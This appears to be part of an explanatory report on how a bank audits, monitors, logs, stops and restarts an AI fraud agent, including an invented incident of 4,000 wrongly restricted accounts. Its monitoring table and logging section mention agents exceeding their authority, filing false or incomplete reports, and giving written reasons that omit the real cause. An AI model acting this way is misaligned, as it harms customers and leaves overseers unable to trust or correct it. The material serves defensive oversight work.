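At 12 minutes each, 600 checks take 120 hours and 3,000 take 600 hours. A good agent can also fail the test, since one with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 600 checks. The bank should decide how many checks to run and how many mistakes to tolerate before it starts. If it keeps adding checks until the result looks good, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

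The count applies to one type of action. If restrictions are 2% of what the agent does, a random sample of 600 actions contains only about 12 of them. Finding no errors in those 12 rules out only error rates above 22%, which is of little use for an action that can block a customer's rent payment. The bank should therefore sample restrictions separately.

Counting mistakes also ignores their size. Among the automatically approved payments in one European card dataset that Deng used, fraud's share was about three times as high by value as by number. An agent can stay within a limit on the number of errors and still lose too much money, so the bank should track both the number of errors and the amount lost.

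Checks also lose value as they age. Deng proves that past audits alone cannot guarantee today's error rate, because the agent's cases may have changed since. The bank has to assume a maximum speed at which the error rate could rise, and subtract the possible rise since the checks from its limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5%, the error rate could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, and the checks are 20 days old on average. The rate could have risen by 0.2 points, so the checks must show that it was below 0.3%. That takes 1,000 clean checks instead of 600. Once the checks are 50 days old on average, no number of clean checks is enough, because the rate could have risen by the full 0.5 points.

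In Deng's simulation with online payments, the system could approve 84.4% automatically if the bank assumed the fraud rate would not change, but only 5.4% if the bank allowed for it to rise by 0.05 points a day. Assuming no change is dangerous, however, if the rate is rising. In Deng's hardest test of that mistake, the method authorised an unsafe action 99.96% of the time.

### Why every update restarts the count

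These calculations allow for gradual change, but an update can change the agent's behaviour suddenly. The 600 checks apply only to the model, instructions, tools and documents in use when they were made. Rewriting one sentence of the instructions may fix one mistake and introduce another, and the old checks would not show either change. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating a system once may not be enough if it changes through model updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications.

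A bank that changes its agent's prompt every week would never finish a count before the next change. It can instead release small changes together once a month, except for urgent security fixes. It also needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce changes and keep the previous version available.

Replaying old cases is a much faster first check on a new version of the agent. The bank runs the new version on, say, 3,000 stored cases and compares its decisions with the old version's. If they agree on 2,900, experts need to read only the other 100. This can reveal a serious fault within hours, before the new version touches an account. Because the agent's decision on the same case can vary between runs, the bank should run each case several times.

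Replaying old cases through a new version of the agent works only if the bank has stored what each system showed at the time. Today's records would show the agent which customers later reported fraud, making it look more accurate than it is. The new version may also request a record that the bank didn't store because the old version never opened it. Old cases don't include new scams, and the outcome of many refused payments is still unknown. If the replay finds no problems, the bank can begin the new count of random checks, but it still needs that count.

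### Faster warning signs

Since the bank learns outcomes slowly, it also needs measures that change within minutes or hours. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. An average can hide these events. At a bank with 10,000 alerts a day, 20 wrongly frozen salary accounts would lower daily accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

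| Measure | Failure it can reveal | How soon it shows | Who responds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions per hour, by type | A bad update or a misread policy | Minutes | Duty manager |
| Refusals by the policy gate | An agent exceeding its authority, or a faulty gate rule | Minutes | Owner of the agent |
| Differences between the agent's notes and the payment system | False reports and unfinished actions | Within an hour | Owner of the agent |
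| Restrictions with the same stated reason | One mistake repeated for many customers | Within hours | Duty manager |
| Tool calls per alert | An agent that has stopped looking for evidence | A day | Owner of the agent |
| Reviewer overrides | Bad proposals, or reviewers who no longer check | Days | Head of the fraud team |
| Holds lifted on appeal | Wrongful holds | Days or weeks | Senior analyst outside the original case |
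| Mistakes found in random expert review | Errors that set off no other alarm | One or two weeks | Independent review team |
| Releases later reported as fraud | Missed fraud, or a weakness that criminals have found | A week to a month or more | Owner of the agent and head of the fraud team |
| Wrongful holds by customer group | Unequal treatment | A month or more | Compliance team |

Some of these numbers are as worrying when they fall as when they rise. If reviewers overrode 4% of proposals last month and 0.2% this month, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the proposals. The planted test cases described earlier can show which. Similarly, a fall in successful appeals is good news only if customers can still reach the bank, and Bank of America customers whose benefit accounts were frozen often could not.

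To compare customer groups fairly, the bank needs to divide each group's wrongful holds by its legitimate payments. If it divides by alerts instead, the agent can appear to treat a group normally even when the fraud score flags that group too often. If the groups are small, collecting enough data for a fair comparison can take months.

There is little published evidence on which warning signs work best for language-model agents. Only one of the 18 fraud and investigation sources that Gabani surveyed focused on model drift.

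### What must the log contain?

When a measure sets off an alarm, staff need to reconstruct what the agent did. Crowell & Moring note that a bank may need records of the system's activity to assess whether an agent stayed within its authority. For each action, the log should contain:

- the case, customer, account and payment numbers;
- the time of every step, from a single clock;
- the versions of the model, instructions, tools and gate rules;
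- everything the agent read, as it stood at that moment;
- every tool call and reply, including errors and refusals;
- the gate's checks, and the name of anyone who approved the action;
- the state of the account before and after;
- every message the customer received;
- the agent's written reason, with a label that identifies it as the agent's own account;
- later corrections, appeals and fraud reports.

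The bank cannot safely reverse a change unless the log records the state before the action, which is easy to forget. The agent should not be able to edit the log. Since the log may include customers' private messages, few employees should be able to read it.

The log should include the agent's written reason because analysts and customers may have relied on it. But that reason may leave out what changed the decision. To find the cause, staff have to change one fact at a time and rerun the case. Suppose the agent restricted an account and gave an unfamiliar device as the reason. Staff mark the device as familiar and run the case 20 times, and the agent still restricts the account 19 times. They then remove the internet address, and the agent restricts the account only once. The address was almost certainly the main cause, even though the agent didn't mention it in its written reason.

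### Can the bank actually stop the agent?

A stop control, or kill switch, removes the agent's power to act while the rest of the fraud system keeps running. Tolomia reports that US examiners now ask about kill switches in routine examinations.

Many banks seem poorly prepared to handle a failing agent. CIMCON, a supplier of risk-management software, cites a June 2026 survey by Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of 230 banking professionals named kill-switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators as their least-prepared area. The headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) overstates this result, because the survey question combined two subjects and a bank can have a kill switch even if this is the area where it is least prepared.

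Having a kill switch also doesn't prove that it works. An article from INFORMS (2026), a society for operations research, describes kill switches that exist on paper but nobody has used under realistic conditions. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, several security chiefs found in tests that some AI services could not be stopped at once and took a series of steps to isolate. A bank should therefore practise stopping the agent on the live system at a quiet hour, and measure the time from using the switch to the agent's last action.

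At any hour, someone on duty must have the authority to use the control without asking the agent's owner. Ordinary software can also trigger it automatically when a measure passes a limit, a mechanism engineers call a circuit breaker.

### An invented incident: 4,000 restricted accounts

The bank, agent and figures in this example are invented. The bank gets 10,000 alerts a day. Its agent may restrict an account for up to 24 hours without approval if it links the account to a confirmed mule. This permission is looser than the earlier example permissions. The agent normally restricts about five accounts an hour, and the gate caps it at 20 requests an hour.

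On Friday at 17:00, the supplier installs a new version of the model. The old version ignored internet addresses shared by many phones, but the new one treats a shared address as evidence that the same person controls the accounts. A mule has been using a mobile network that gives thousands of customers the same address. The previous week, an engineer had also given the agent a tool that restricts up to 200 accounts in one request. The gate counts requests instead of accounts, so the agent can restrict 4,000 accounts in 20 requests without exceeding the cap.

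The agent sends the first list at 17:20 and then another every minute. By 17:39 it has restricted 4,000 accounts.

The bank counts restrictions in the account system as well as requests at the gate, and sends an alarm at 15 an hour. The alarm goes off at 17:21, but the duty manager is on another call and doesn't see it until 17:32. She opens ten of the accounts, finds no sign of fraud and uses the stop control at 17:41, two minutes after the last list.

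A circuit breaker could have stopped the agent after the first 200 accounts. If restrictions arrived independently at an average of five an hour, a breaker set to trip at 15 in an hour would raise a false alarm about twice a year. Real cases come in clusters, so false alarms would be more frequent, but each would require only a short period of manual work.

The stop control withdraws the agent's credential and makes the gate reject its requests. Staff also cancel queued requests and watch the account system for ten minutes to confirm that no new restrictions appear. They save the logs before anyone tries to repair the agent. An article in the National Law Review recommends similar preparations, including being able to suspend agents, revoke their access, preserve prompts and activity logs, reverse unauthorised actions and keep critical work going by other means.

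The analysts cannot take over all the agent's work, because it normally settles about 400 alerts an hour and ten analysts can finish at most 50. The bank therefore switches to a fallback rule that it wrote and tested in advance. Ordinary software uses the fraud score and the amount to release the payments with a low expected loss and cancel most of the others. The analysts handle the payments with the most at stake. This rule makes more mistakes than the agent does on a normal day, but the bank knows roughly how many to expect.

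Once the bank stops the agent, the agent can no longer extend existing holds, and some payments go through automatically when a hold expires. To avoid releasing fraudulent payments this way, the fallback software extends the riskiest holds, within the legal limit, until an analyst can review them.

**Finding and reversing the actions.** Staff search the payment and account systems for every change made with the agent's credential since 17:00. They find the 4,000 restrictions and 14 released transfers. They do not ask the agent for a list, because it may be wrong. They then work in this order:

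1. They phone the banks that received two suspicious transfers among the 14, because criminals may move that money within minutes.
2. They set aside 40 restricted accounts for which the bank has separate evidence of fraud, including the mule's. An analyst will decide each of these.
3. They look for suspicious payments waiting in the other 3,960 accounts and put a hold on each one, since lifting the restriction would otherwise send the money.
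4. They lift the restriction on 20 accounts and check that cards work and that any older restriction is still in place.
5. They lift the rest in batches, starting with customers who have reported hardship or have bills due that evening.
6. They list the payments that failed and ask each customer before sending one again, because she may already have paid another way.
7. They remove the false suspicion from case notes, from the past cases that the agent searches, from the fraud score's training data and from any database shared with other banks.

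The fourth step protects customers who had asked the bank to block new payees before the incident. The bank returns their accounts to their state at 17:00, because removing every restriction would also remove the blocks they had requested. By 21:00, all 3,960 accounts work again.

**Telling customers and supervisors.** At 18:15 the bank texts the 3,960 customers, since some cannot use the app. The message says that the bank restricted their accounts by mistake, that they did nothing wrong, and that they can call the number on their card if they need money urgently. It contains no link, because criminals will soon send imitations. A person writes it, and the bank sends a second message when the account works again. The bank handles the other 40 customers separately, following the secrecy rules.

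The bank also calls its supervisor that evening. It is unclear whether a faulty update that affects 4,000 customers triggers the 36-hour reporting duty, so the bank records when it learned each fact and how it reached its decision. The board needs a report too. Morrison Foerster says such internal reports may include incidents, control exceptions and customer remediation.

The bank compensates customers without waiting for claims, because a customer struggling to pay her rent may be the least able to fill in a form. It uses the list of failed payments to find late fees, then invites customers to report losses its records don't show, such as a missed train or a lost flat.

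| Group | Customers | Average payment | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone restricted by mistake | 3,960 | $25 | $99,000 |
| Customers with a failed payment, in addition | 300 | $80 | $24,000 |
| Customers with a serious loss, in addition | 20 | $1,500 | $30,000 |

The total is $153,000. The bank also checks who was affected. Customers without broadband at home rely more on mobile networks, so the mistake probably harmed poorer people more. If so, the flat $25 payment may be too low for many of them.

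**Restarting the agent.** The bank set its restart conditions before the incident, so nobody has to negotiate them while the backlog grows. Engineers must first reproduce the failure. They rerun the agent on the restricted accounts with the shared address removed, and it no longer restricts them. They then change the gate so that it counts accounts, limit each request to one account, and connect the alarm to the stop control. Staff test these changes by running a deliberately faulty agent on dummy accounts.

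The corrected version replays old cases, now including the 4,000, and returns to shadow mode. Then it may propose restrictions, but an analyst must approve each one and a second expert checks it independently. The bank sets a limit of 0.1% for wrongful restrictions, which requires 3,000 checks that find no mistakes. At five restrictions an hour, or 120 a day, that takes at least 25 days. A manager outside the agent's team then decides whether it may act alone again. Meanwhile, the bank can let the agent resume holding payments after a shorter test, because there are many more holds to check and each one ends within hours.
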